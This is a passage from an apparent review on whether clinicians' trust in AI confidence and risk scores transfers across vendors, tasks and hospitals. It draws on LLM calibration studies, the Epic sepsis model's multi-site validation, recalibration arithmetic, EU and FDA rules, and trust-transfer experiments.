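Doctors are likely to carry their level of trust from one model to another by the same vendor, since the same company built and tested both. But the vendor may be a poor guide to how well calibrated a model's scores are. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six chatbots 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions each and asked them to rate their certainty from 0 to 100. The average calibration error was 0.063 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 0.127 for its older GPT-4o, and 0.060 for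 Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two OpenAI models therefore differed more from each other than GPT-5 did from Claude. All three models are now out of date, and two models with equal calibration errors can still differ if one is overconfident and the other underconfident.

A doctor may even switch between two models from the same vendor without knowing it. *Is a score enough?* (Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a software update can change an image's score from 3 to 2. Unless the vendor explains what changed, radiologists will keep reading the new scores by the old standard.

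The same "90%" can mean different things on two vendors' tools, so carrying trust from one to the other is possibly the least justified kind of transfer, though it is the most tempting. The Lunit program tested in *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* scores mammograms from 0% to 100%, where 100% means the highest suspicion of cancer, but a high score need not mean a high probability of cancer. Suppose one tool's 90% means that such predictions are right nine times out of ten, while another's means that a mammogram looks more suspicious than 90% of all mammograms. If one woman in 100 has cancer, only about one in ten women in the second tool's top tenth would have it, even if that group included every cancer.

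Bernstein and colleagues propose to solve this by printing local error rates beside each score. In their example, 98% of mammograms that score 0.2 or higher show no cancer, and 0.24% of those that score below 0.2 show cancer. Error rates would give different tools a common unit, so a doctor who had learned what to do at a given error rate could apply that anywhere. The proposal is untested. The 98% is also an average over everyone at or above the threshold, as a positive predictive value is. Cabitza's Local Predictive Value would be more useful because it counts only cases with similar scores.

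A person who asks a general-purpose chatbot about a rash and then about a drug dose is using the same software both times, so they have good reason to trust both answers in the same way. But Boie and colleagues found that the average calibration error of the chatbots they tested ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the chatbots were overconfident. Someone who learned to read a chatbot's confidence from skin questions would have learned in the specialty where that confidence was most dependable. The threefold gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because it compares the best and worst of 20 specialties, each tested with only 100 questions.

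Accuracy also varies with the kind of question, even within one specialty. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, chatbots correctly answered 98.1% of questions on terminology and 96.7% of those that linked findings to anatomy. The odds of failure were about five times as high for questions about how certain a diagnosis was, which would put accuracy at roughly 84%. A patient who tested a chatbot by asking what a few words in the report meant would overestimate its reliability.

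Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) show in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* how generalizing from a model's successes can make a better model do worse in practice. They give the example of one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model succeed at the harder calculus will probably trust it with the easier kind too and get wrong answers, while a user of the first model will stick to arithmetic. The models they tested showed a similar pattern when mistakes had serious consequences, as mistakes about drug doses can, because people drew overconfident conclusions about the largest models from short interactions.

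People trust some kinds of AI more than others. Everett and colleagues cite a survey of 48,340 people in which respondents trusted healthcare AI more than generative AI. A chatbot that answers a medical question belongs to both categories, so how much people trust it may depend on which category they have in mind.

### How much past experience should count

When an AI system moves to a new task, its accuracy may differ, which is a reason for users to give their past experience with it less weight, but not to disregard it. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, go further and expect rational users to reset their beliefs for the same reason. Their participants did not do so.

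Suppose that before using a system, a doctor expects accuracies of *μ*₁ in one domain and *μ*₂ in another, and is equally uncertain about both. Let *r* be the correlation between them, which is high if systems that do unusually well in the first domain also tend to do unusually well in the second. If the doctor then learns that the accuracy in the first domain is exactly *a*, the best linear estimate for the second is

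*μ*₂ + *r*(*a* − *μ*₁).

The doctor should therefore carry over a fraction *r* of the difference between the observed and expected accuracy. If the mean accuracy is 0.7 in both domains, *r* is 0.3 and the observed accuracy is 0.9, the estimate for the second domain is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. The doctor should start afresh at 0.7 only if *r* is 0, and expect 0.9 again only if *r* is 1. If the second task is harder and its mean is 0.6, the estimate is 0.66, so the doctor should trust the system less than in the first domain but more than they would have without the good experience.

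Doctors never know a system's accuracy exactly, and a short record deserves less weight than a long one. The table assumes that the doctor's initial uncertainty about the accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.10 and that the system was right in 90% of the cases the doctor saw.

| Correlation *r* | Accuracy known exactly | 50 cases seen | 10 cases seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
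| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

When *r* is 0.3, even exact knowledge of the first domain leaves the doctor very uncertain about the second, because it reduces the standard deviation only from 0.10 to 0.095. The doctor starts with a slightly better estimate, but after about 19 cases with known outcomes in the new domain, those outcomes should count for as much as that estimate.

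*Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2018) models how people's trust in a robot transfers from one task to another. In the model, trust transfers less when the tasks are less alike, so a robot that picks up a bottle gains more trust for picking up a can than for crossing a room. One version also sets initial trust lower for tasks that seem hard.

Nobody knows *r* for most pairs of medical tools, but results from general-purpose models give a hint. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between models' results on benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 within a category. Medicine was not a separate category. If *r* were 0.68, the estimate would rise from 0.76 to 0.84. That value is probably too high for this purpose, because many of the benchmarks cover models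 from several years, and newer models score higher than older ones on nearly everything. A doctor who knows that a chatbot is new should already start with a higher expectation, so experience with it would add less.

A second analysis, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, found a large component of general ability and a smaller one, named after Anthropic's Claude models, that was at the edge of statistical significance. Models that scored high on the smaller component seemed good at tasks with many steps but worse at vision and mathematics. If that pattern is real, a chatbot that handles a hospital's paperwork well may still be poor at reading a photograph of a rash.

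A doctor can apply the same calculation to overconfidence as to the level of trust. Suppose such programs typically overstate their reliability by 5 points, and the old one overstated it by 15. With *r* = 0.3, the doctor should expect the new one to overstate it by 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 8 points. When nobody has checked whether scores mean the same in both domains, a partial correction like this is a better guess than assuming the old link between scores and reliability still holds unchanged.

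### Reasons to expect useful transfer

One argument for useful transfer is that systems with a shared architecture should fail in similar places. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 language models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. A shared architecture raised this rate by about eight percentage points and a shared company by about seven. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

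*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Part of this correlation comes from defining error as the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1). Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular weakness.

Both papers compare models on the same questions. They suggest that if one chatbot misjudges a rash, another may well do the same, so a doctor who knows the first one's weak spots knows something about the second. They don't show that a chatbot that is good with rashes is also good with doses. A tumour classifier and a skin program take in different images and look for different diseases, so knowing where one fails may not help with the other.

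A shared score format has a clearer benefit, because users don't have to relearn whether a high score is good or bad. In one version of Li and Steyvers' experiment, higher confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong. In the last 20 rounds, 44% of participants in that version were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in the other versions. A hospital could create this problem by showing a reliability score for one program and, for another, an unreliability score like the one Myers and colleagues developed for GRACE.

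Even if higher scores mean greater reliability in both domains, a score of 0.9 may not indicate the same level of reliability in each. If it does, users may still interpret it differently. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) argues that the domain can change the meaning people give to a cue as well as their initial trust.

Of the things a doctor learns about using AI, how to check its output may transfer best to other domains. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) treats calibrated reliance as a teachable skill, in which students adjust how much they verify to the tool and the task. One rule they learn, to check every reference that an AI generates, works with any chatbot. Manual skills give some reason for caution, though, because they don't always transfer between devices. In *Using simulation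 to explore the impact of device design*, people who had practised inserting one type of intravenous cannula until they were fluent did significantly worse with a type they hadn't trained on.

If a score always shows doctors when to check, they may also get better at reading scores without getting better at finding errors. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) proposes testing people on new claims without the AI and comparing them with others who practised checking without it. A doctor could do well with the score on the screen and still do worse on that test than those who practised without the AI.

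Checking also depends on expertise, which a doctor may have in one domain but not another. A radiologist who doubts the tumour classifier can study the scan again, but may have to ask a dermatologist about a doubtful photograph of a mole. A drug dose is easier to check, because almost any doctor can look it up within a minute. When a check is that quick and an error could kill, the doctor should check every time, and it matters much less whether their trust in the chatbot has transferred correctly.

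## Whether a score keeps its meaning in another hospital or specialty

A score of 0.90 can be accurate in one hospital and badly wrong in another, even with the same model and scanner. The simplest cause is that the disease is more common in one hospital than in the other.

### When the disease is rarer or more common

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a program that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. At Emory Healthcare in Georgia, one alert threshold had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 94%, meaning that 94% of patients without sepsis stayed below it. Lee and See use "specificity" in a different sense, to describe trust. Sepsis rates in the study's four health systems ranged from 1.8% to 6.4%. The table shows how the alert would classify 10,000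 patients at three of these rates if Emory's sensitivity and specificity held.

| Sepsis rate | Patients with sepsis | Correct alerts | False alarms | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 180 | 108 | 589 | 15% |
| 3.5% | 350 | 210 | 579 | 27% |
| 6.4% | 640 | 384 | 562 | 41% |

The number of false alarms barely changes, but at the lowest rate there are far fewer real cases to find.

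Calibrated probabilities can go wrong for the same reason. Suppose a cancer centre develops the tumour classifier on its own patients, half of whom have tumours, and a general hospital installs it where only one patient in ten has one. Assume that patients with tumours look the same to the model in both places, and that patients without tumours do too. The general hospital can then correct the displayed probability using odds, which are the probability of a tumour divided by the probability of no tumour:

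local odds = displayed odds × (local prevalence odds / original prevalence odds).

A displayed probability of 0.90 means odds of 9. The prevalence odds are 1 at the cancer centre and 1/9 at the general hospital, so the odds for the same result at the general hospital are 9 × 1/9 = 1, a probability of 0.50. Negative results, however, become more reliable there. The next table shows how often predictions with a displayed confidence of 0.90 would be correct.

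| Patients with a tumour | Positive predictions correct | Negative predictions correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 30% | 79% | 95% |
| 10% | 50% | 99% |
| 2% | 16% | 99.8% |

This might not show in the model's overall accuracy. If its sensitivity and specificity are both 85%, it is right for 85% of patients in every row.

Cabitza and colleagues argue that calibration is more robust and transportable than measures such as positive predictive value. Whether that is true depends on why the disease is rarer at the general hospital. If the patients there are simply younger and the model uses age properly, its probabilities need no correction. But the cancer centre may see only patients who another doctor already suspected had a tumour. If the model has no data on that suspicion, its probabilities will be too high everywhere else.

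### Changes that a density check misses

Other differences between hospitals alter the data themselves. Suppose the classifier's raw score for a tumour rises by two points with each step in image brightness, and a new scanner makes every image one step brighter. A scan of the same patient that would have received a probability of 0.50 now gets 0.88, so the model is more confident in a case where it should be unsure.

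A density check, which compares the patient with the training patients, would flag this scan if it were brighter than anything in the training data, but not if that data included equally bright images, such as scans of large tumours. It would also miss a change in prevalence, because it examines one patient at a time and each may resemble the training patients.

The most serious gap in these checks is that they can't detect a change in the link between symptoms and disease. For example, doctors at one hospital might give antibiotics only when they strongly suspect an infection, and 80% of their patients with a fever, a fast pulse and an antibiotic order might have sepsis. At a second hospital, where surgeons give antibiotics routinely, only 30% of patients with the same record might have it. A model trained at the first hospital would give these patients a probability of 0.80 at both. The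 density check would pass them because the training data contain many such patients, and the local fit check would pass them because it uses outcomes from the first hospital. Only outcomes from the second hospital could show that the score is wrong there.

Wong and colleagues suggest that something like this may have happened with the first version of the sepsis program, which used antibiotics as a predictor.

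The definition of the disease can also differ. Version 2 of the program was trained to predict sepsis as defined by the Sepsis-3 criteria, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Wong and colleagues note that these criteria don't fully agree with what physicians conclude when they review the records. A doctor who compares the alerts with their own diagnoses may therefore find the alerts less reliable than the published figures suggest.

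### The Epic sepsis model in different hospitals

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. Several external validations, which test a model on patients from outside the developer's data, found poor discrimination and calibration, including one that Wong, Otles and colleagues published in 2021. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUROCs for predicted risk in such tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

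Version 2 followed in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits, using scores it had produced during routine care. The score runs from 0 to 100, and the program updates it every 15 minutes. For each health system, the researchers found the threshold that detected 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | Threshold | Specificity | Alerts that were correct | AUROC |
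|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% | 0.82 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% | 0.85 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% | 0.90 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% | 0.92 |

Prevalence doesn't explain these differences. Michigan had more sepsis than Emory, so its alerts should have been right more often, but they were right only half as often because the false alarm rate was almost three times as high. Oregon also had more sepsis than Emory, but it had more false alarms among patients who didn't have it, so the two had nearly the same share of correct alerts.

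At Michigan, a threshold of 14 misses 40% of cases. A doctor who had learned at Emory to worry about scores of 37 would miss even more if they waited for that score at Michigan.

The score also does not appear to be a percentage chance of sepsis. If it were, at least 35% of the MetroHealth patients who reached a score of 35 should have developed sepsis, but only 20% did. At Michigan, the score and the percentage nearly match, at 14 and 13%. Patients who crossed the threshold only briefly would lower the share of correct alerts, but they probably don't explain the gap at MetroHealth. Their effect should have been largest at Michigan, where a typical patient had 93 scores, compared with 11 at MetroHealth.

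One likely reason for the variation is where patients developed sepsis. The model did best at Emory and MetroHealth, where most cases began in the emergency department, and worse at the two university centres, where most began later. Wong and colleagues think sepsis that develops in hospital is harder to predict. Four health systems are too few to separate this from other differences, such as how complex the patients' illnesses were.

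All four health systems had adjusted version 2 to their own past patients before using it. So local adjustment didn't give the score a common meaning, and it may have contributed to the differences, since each system was in effect running its own model. The effect of adjustment on accuracy is unknown because Wong and colleagues could not test the unadjusted version. Version 2 did outperform version 1 at every site.

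These results are for a risk score. There is less evidence on confidence and reliability scores, but it supports the same conclusion. Boie and colleagues found that the same chatbots were much better calibrated in some specialties than in others. With classifiers built for a single task, even the model changes between specialties. The skin program is a different model from the tumour classifier, so a hospital would have to establish separately what the skin program's scores mean.

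### How many local cases recalibration needs

Correcting for prevalence is the easiest remedy, because the hospital needs only a fairly precise estimate of how common the disease is among the patients it will use the model on. If 20 of 200 recent patients had a tumour, the true rate could plausibly be between 6% and 14%, and the corrected value of a displayed 0.90 score could be between about 0.36 and 0.60. With 1,000 patients and the same proportion of tumours, the range for the corrected value narrows to 0.44–0.55.

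If the scores are also too extreme or too cautious, the hospital can fit two numbers, *a* and *b*, to patients whose scores and diagnoses it has:

ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) = *a* + *b* ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

Here *p* is the displayed probability and *q* is the corrected one. Changing *a* moves every score up or down, and a value of *b* below 1 makes the scores less extreme. Setting *b* to 1 gives the correction for prevalence.

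The number of patients with the disease usually limits how well this works. At Michigan's sepsis rate, a hospital needs about 2,400 patients to see 100 cases. That is easy for Michigan, which recorded 1,345 cases in four months, but a small skin clinic might need years to see 100 melanomas.

A hospital could instead count how often predictions with scores near 0.90 are correct. It would need about 140 such predictions with known diagnoses to estimate this to within five percentage points, and about 380 to estimate it to within three. It would need the same number again for each scanner or ward it wanted to check separately. The 200 labelled cases that were enough for some of the chest X-ray systems described earlier are therefore at the low end of what a hospital should plan for.

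None of these corrections is enough when the relationship between symptoms and disease has changed. Suppose half of the patients with a score of 0.80 got it because of a routine antibiotic order, and 30% of that half have sepsis. The other half got it because of low blood pressure, and 80% of them have sepsis. Recalibration would give all of these patients a score of 0.55, which matches their average risk but is too high for the first group and too low for the second. The developer would have to retrain the model, or at least calibrate the two groups separately.

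### Monitoring and stated limits

Even a well-calibrated score can become outdated. Cabitza and colleagues write that changes in clinical practice, diagnostic criteria, laboratory technology and patient populations can quickly degrade a model, and they complain that most developers don't plan for monitoring.

Kelly proposes that the vendor produce calibration figures for the whole population and for each subgroup, and that the hospital's governance team verify them every year and whenever the model or the patient population changes. Most of these measures have no accepted limit, but Kelly suggests that a hospital could treat a statistically significant rise in calibration error since deployment as a breach of the vendor's promises.

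That rule depends heavily on the hospital's size. A large hospital would detect rises too small to matter, while a small one could miss serious problems. Suppose predictions scored 0.90 are now right only 80% of the time. Out of 20 verified predictions, the hospital would expect 16 to be correct, but even if the score were still accurate, 16 or fewer would be correct about 13% of the time. Kelly also recommends tracking how uncertain the model is and how often it withholds a prediction. Hospitals can do this daily without waiting for diagnoses, but it wouldn't reveal the antibiotic problem, because the model's confidence wouldn't change.

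Monitoring is harder once doctors act on the alerts. Under the Sepsis-3 criteria, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if doctors take a culture and give antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to do both can therefore make the patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis, and the alert as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy, although sepsis rates at the four health systems stayed close to their earlier levels. With the tumour classifier, the hospital might biopsy most patients with a positive result and few with a negative one, so it would learn much more about false alarms than about missed tumours.

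Vendors can also state which patients a score is valid for. Epic advises against relying on version 2 during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because the scores vary too much. This limit is clear, but the share of sepsis cases it excludes depends on how quickly a hospital gets its blood tests done. It excluded 10% at Emory and 30% at Michigan. A hospital therefore needs to know how many of its patients fall outside the stated population, and what staff should do for them instead.

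### Could different vendors share one scale?

Even if vendors agreed that 0.90 must always mean a 90% chance of being correct, the same score from two programs could differ in reliability. Suppose one vendor calibrates its tumour classifier on a group of patients in which half have tumours, and another uses a group in which one in ten does. Both report their results honestly. In a clinic where one patient in ten has a tumour, a positive result with a score of 0.90 could be right half the time with the first program and nine times in ten with the second.

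Vendors would also have to agree on what counts as correct. When Wong and colleagues evaluated each score separately, a score above the threshold was followed by sepsis within four hours 2–4% of the time, and by sepsis at some point in the hospital stay 13–26% of the time. Two vendors could choose different time limits and both describe their score as the probability of sepsis.

A common scale is more realistic inside one hospital, which could recalibrate every program on its own patients with the same definitions and time limits. The printed error rates that Bernstein and colleagues propose would work this way. But the hospital would need enough cases for each program, and the scale would apply only there. Even a single vendor doesn't have one scale. As of August 2025, 95 organisations used version 2 of Epic's model and more than 100 still used version 1, and both versions give scores from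 0 to 100.

### What European and American rules require

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, will require vendors to disclose some of this information. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), AI-enabled medical devices generally fall under the Act's rules for high-risk systems if an outside body must assess them.

The current text in the European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its tested and expected accuracy, the measures used, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. A different scanner or a much lower disease rate seems to qualify. Where appropriate, vendors must also report performance for specific groups of patients. Article 15, as Kelly summarises it, requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, and vendors must declare the accuracy figures.

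Neither article requires a score for individual predictions. Article 13 does require that users be able to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. A vendor could offer a reliability score for that purpose, or could try to comply with overall figures and a good explanation of their limits.

These obligations don't apply to medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The regulation also lets the European Commission limit requirements that duplicate those in device law, if device law is equally protective. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee supported removing this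 duplication for medical devices, as caleaeuropeana.ro reported in *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. This is a negotiating position and hasn't changed the law.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) updated its guidance on clinical decision support software in January 2026. The guidance describes which programs are exempt from regulation as medical devices. Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* (2026) explains that programs that analyse medical images are not exempt, so the tumour classifier and the skin program would both remain devices. For other software, the FDA focuses on whether the clinician can understand the basis of a recommendation, according to Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). A developer could meet that test with an explanation and no reliability score, whereas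 Cabitza and Parimbelli want reliability scores to take priority over explanations. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) reports that the update also dropped a discussion of automation bias and urgent decisions.

FDA guidance isn't legally binding and doesn't appear to require a score for individual predictions. Kelly describes how a manufacturer can get FDA approval in advance for planned changes to a model, which is relevant to recalibration. The plan must specify the tests and the results that a change must achieve. Extending the model to a new patient population may require a new application.

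More US guidance is likely because the FDA has made AI one of its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper covers monitoring after deployment but sets no requirements (National Law Review, 2026, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). For now, a hospital that wants calibrated scores for individual predictions, and evidence that they stay calibrated for its own patients, will probably have to require both in its purchase contract.

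## Experiments on trust carried from one task or system to another

A hospital can check whether a score keeps its meaning by comparing predictions with diagnoses, but it needs experiments on people to find out how much trust its doctors carry over from one program to the next. Researchers have run several such experiments, though mostly with members of the public, and with robots, chatbots or drones rather than medical software.

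### One AI system, several tasks

Biswas and colleagues had 240 American adults use a simulated AI assistant for three tasks. The researchers scripted its answers so that it was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures. The tasks came in random order, with ten questions each. For each question, participants chose to answer it themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

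Participants carried some of their trust in the AI from one task to the next. Those whose estimate of its chance of being right was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one task tended to start the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. For example, someone who finished the grammar task at 60% would typically start the travel-planning task 3 to 4 points above someone who finished at 50%.

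Some carry-over of trust is justified if an AI's accuracy on one task is correlated with its accuracy on another, though Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over as irrational. A carry-over of 30% to 40% is not obviously too much, and the correlation Epoch AI found between benchmark categories might justify more.

Carrying trust from one task to the next misled participants in this experiment. Each participant met each level of accuracy once, so the AI was right 45% of the time on average in the task after the 90% one, and 75% of the time in the task after the 30% one. But participants had no way of knowing that good performance in one task predicted worse performance in the next, and few real assistants are excellent with pictures and very poor at grammar.

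### Learning or disposition

The 3 to 4 points may not all come from experience with the AI. A person who likes automation will rate it highly at the end of one task and at the start of the next, which would produce a correlation even if nobody learned anything. Biswas and colleagues measured general trust in automation on a five-point scale before the experiment, and each extra point went with a starting expectation 8.4 points higher. But when they checked whether personal differences explained the carry-over, they adjusted for AI literacy and how much people enjoy thinking, but not for general trust in automation.

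One analysis in their appendix compares each participant only with themselves, which removes every stable difference between people. The carry-over then falls from 3 or 4 points to 0.4, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.414). Taken alone, this suggests that disposition explains nearly all of the carry-over.

That analysis probably removes too much, though, because it uses only two starting expectations per person, one for the second task and one for the third. If someone starts and ends the second task unusually optimistic but is back to normal when the third begins, a high belief is followed by a lower starting expectation, which makes carry-over look weaker than it is.

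The random order of the tasks gives better evidence. After the task the AI got 90% right, participants began the next task with expectations about 5 points higher, on average, than after the task it got 30% right. Disposition can't explain this difference, because the order was random. The tasks themselves could partly explain it, though. The AI was always bad at grammar and good with pictures, and people may take failure at grammar as an especially bad sign.

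Another analysis, which controlled for the belief participants had formed by the end of the previous task, found no significant effect of that task's accuracy. The two results are compatible, because accuracy should have no further effect in such an analysis if it affects later expectations only by changing that belief. Disposition probably explains part of the carry-over, and experience with the AI explains some of the rest.

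### Slow correction

Within each task, participants also changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule implies. Under that rule, the size of the change depends on how firmly someone holds their starting belief. To measure this, the researchers asked participants before the task what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one. For example, someone who starts at 60%, and would go up to 64% after a right answer and down to 54% after a wrong one, gives the starting belief the weight of nine earlier cases, since (0.6 × 9 + 1)/10 = 0.64.

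A doctor who carries over a wrong expectation and revises it too little could hold it for some time. Suppose a doctor expects a new program to be right 80% of the time and gives that expectation the weight of ten cases, and the program is right in 18 of its first 30 cases. By Bayes' rule, the doctor should now expect it to be right (8 + 18)/40, or 65%, of the time. A doctor who moved half as far would still expect 72.5%, although the program has been right in 60% of cases.

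The effect on behaviour may be modest. When participants' belief in the AI was 10 points higher, their odds of letting it answer were about 20% higher, so a carry-over of 3 or 4 points would raise those odds by only 6% to 8%. At the same level of belief in the AI, participants who were 10 points more confident in their own ability had about 14% lower odds of letting it answer. A radiologist who starts using a program for skin lesions may therefore rely on it more than on the tumour classifier, without trusting it more, because they know less about skin.

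### Errors made with high confidence

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) studied an AI that, unlike the assistant in that experiment, gave a confidence score with each answer. Participants saw 60 questions with the AI's answers. For each one, they decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then learned whether they had won. The questions were about invented facts, such as which painting someone had discovered in a hidden vault, so nobody could know the answers and the confidence score was the only useful clue.

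On ordinary questions, the AI was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. A control group saw only ordinary questions. Another group saw ten ordinary questions, then five that the AI got wrong with a confidence between 70% and 100%, and then 45 more ordinary ones.

The five confident errors had a lasting effect. Bets averaged about 7 cents in the control group and 5 cents in the group that saw the errors. The researchers then varied the number of confident errors. The table shows participants' winnings from question 19 onwards, and how they did after question 40, long after the errors.

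| Confident errors | Winnings | Average bet after question 40 | Correct decisions after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 207 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% |
| 1 | 188 cents | 6.4 cents | 88% |
| 3 | 193 cents | 5.9 cents | 82% |
| 5 | 158 cents | 5.3 cents | 90% |
| 7 | 147 cents | 5.5 cents | 86% |
| 9 | 118 cents | 5.8 cents | 84% |

By the end, people who had seen five confident errors could again use the score to tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the control group, who had seen none. But they were still reluctant to rely on it and bet 1.5 cents less per question. Someone who decides correctly 90% of the time gains an average of 0.8 cents for every cent they bet, so betting 1.5 cents less reduces their winnings by 1.2 cents per question. That is about the difference between the two groups, who won 4.0 cents per question after five confident errors and 5.2 in the control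 group.

Dhuliawala and colleagues use the bets as a measure of trust in the AI. But participants could also bet that the AI was wrong, so a small bet means they doubted their own reading of the score, not that they expected the AI to fail. This makes the experiment more relevant to reliability scores than one on trust in the AI's answers alone.

A real program might damage trust less with the same number of errors. Dhuliawala and colleagues call the ordinary questions calibrated, but every answer with a confidence above 55% was right. Participants who had learned this then saw five confident answers in a row turn out wrong. Users of a calibrated program would already have seen some predictions with 90% confidence turn out wrong, so another error would probably surprise them less. Even in this experiment, a single confident error lowered bets by only 0.5 cents, which could be due to chance.

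Five such errors in a row are also a good reason for caution. A calibrated program that averaged 85% confidence on five predictions would get all five wrong less than once in 10,000 times. A doctor who saw this should suspect that something had changed, such as the scanner. Participants' mistake was to stay cautious long after the fault had gone.

Another group saw five correct answers given with very low confidence instead of the confident errors. Their bets fell less, but their winnings still dropped to 4.2 cents per question. This asymmetry is an argument against Vodrahalli and colleagues' approach of exaggerating confidence, because exaggeration makes confident errors more common.

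Dhuliawala and colleagues tested whether distrust spreads by mixing trivia and mathematics questions and putting confident errors in only one type. Each question was labeled by type. Bets then fell by 0.94 cents on the affected type and by 0.53 cents on the other. The second drop was more than half the size of the first, even though the score was still as reliable as before on those questions. Participants distinguished only slightly between the types, betting an average of 5.0 cents on the affected type and 5.4 cents on the other.

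It was reasonable for some distrust to spread from one set of scores to the other, since the same system produced both and might have had a general fault. Similarly, if the tumour classifier made several confident errors on images from a new scanner, the doctor might start to discount its scores on images from the old scanner too. That would be sensible until somebody traced the errors to the new scanner, after which the doctor would be discounting useful scores for no reason.

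### The same robot in a different job

In Soh and colleagues' model, trust transfers less between unlike tasks. They also ran an experiment in which people watched a robot pick up an object. *Multi-device trust transfer* (Okuoka, Enami and colleagues, 2022) reports that the results fit that pattern, and that success at a hard task also raised trust in an easier one. A doctor who saw the tumour classifier recognise a rare cancer might likewise expect it to recognise the common ones. Vafa and colleagues warn about this kind of inference.

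*Trust Transfer in Robots between Task Environments* (Law, Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz, 2024) tested whether people's trust in a robot carries over from one place to another. In virtual reality, 26 people spent three minutes on a spaceship with a robot that repaired damaged tubes. They then went to a warehouse and rated how much they trusted the robot with ten jobs there. Another 25 people saw only the warehouse. Overall, the two groups rated the robot similarly on trust and capability and assigned it a similar number of jobs.

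The groups differed clearly only in how much they trusted the robot to repair broken equipment. Median trust was 3.5 out of 5 among people who had worked with the robot on the spaceship and 2 among the others. The first group knew that the robot had a welding tool, which the others could not easily see. Their higher trust may have come from this knowledge rather than from a general impression that the robot was good at its work. Knowing what a system can do seems a better basis for trust in a new setting than such an impression.

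In a second study, 29 more people saw the robot make four mistakes while they were learning the task, such as mishearing where to go and failing to recognise a damaged tube. Their trust in the warehouse was no lower. But the robot soon recovered from each mistake and then worked properly, so this was a mild test of whether the effect of failure carries over. Both studies had only 25 to 29 people in each group, so they could have missed small or moderate effects.

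The third study tested whether the similarity between two jobs affects how trust transfers from one to the other. For each of four pairs of jobs, 52 people watched the robot do one job and rated their trust in it for the other. Across all participants, similarity did not predict trust. The correlation was positive for 12 people, negative for 23 and absent for 17. Law and colleagues conclude that transfer depends on the individual rather than on the task or setting. Four pairs per person are too few to support this conclusion, because even if similarity made no difference to anyone, chance alone would produce positive correlations for some people and negative ones for others.

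These results suggest that a few minutes with a system may have little influence on what people expect of it elsewhere. A year with a medical program might have much more influence. The results don't refute Soh and colleagues' finding that similarity mattered within one setting.

### From one system to another

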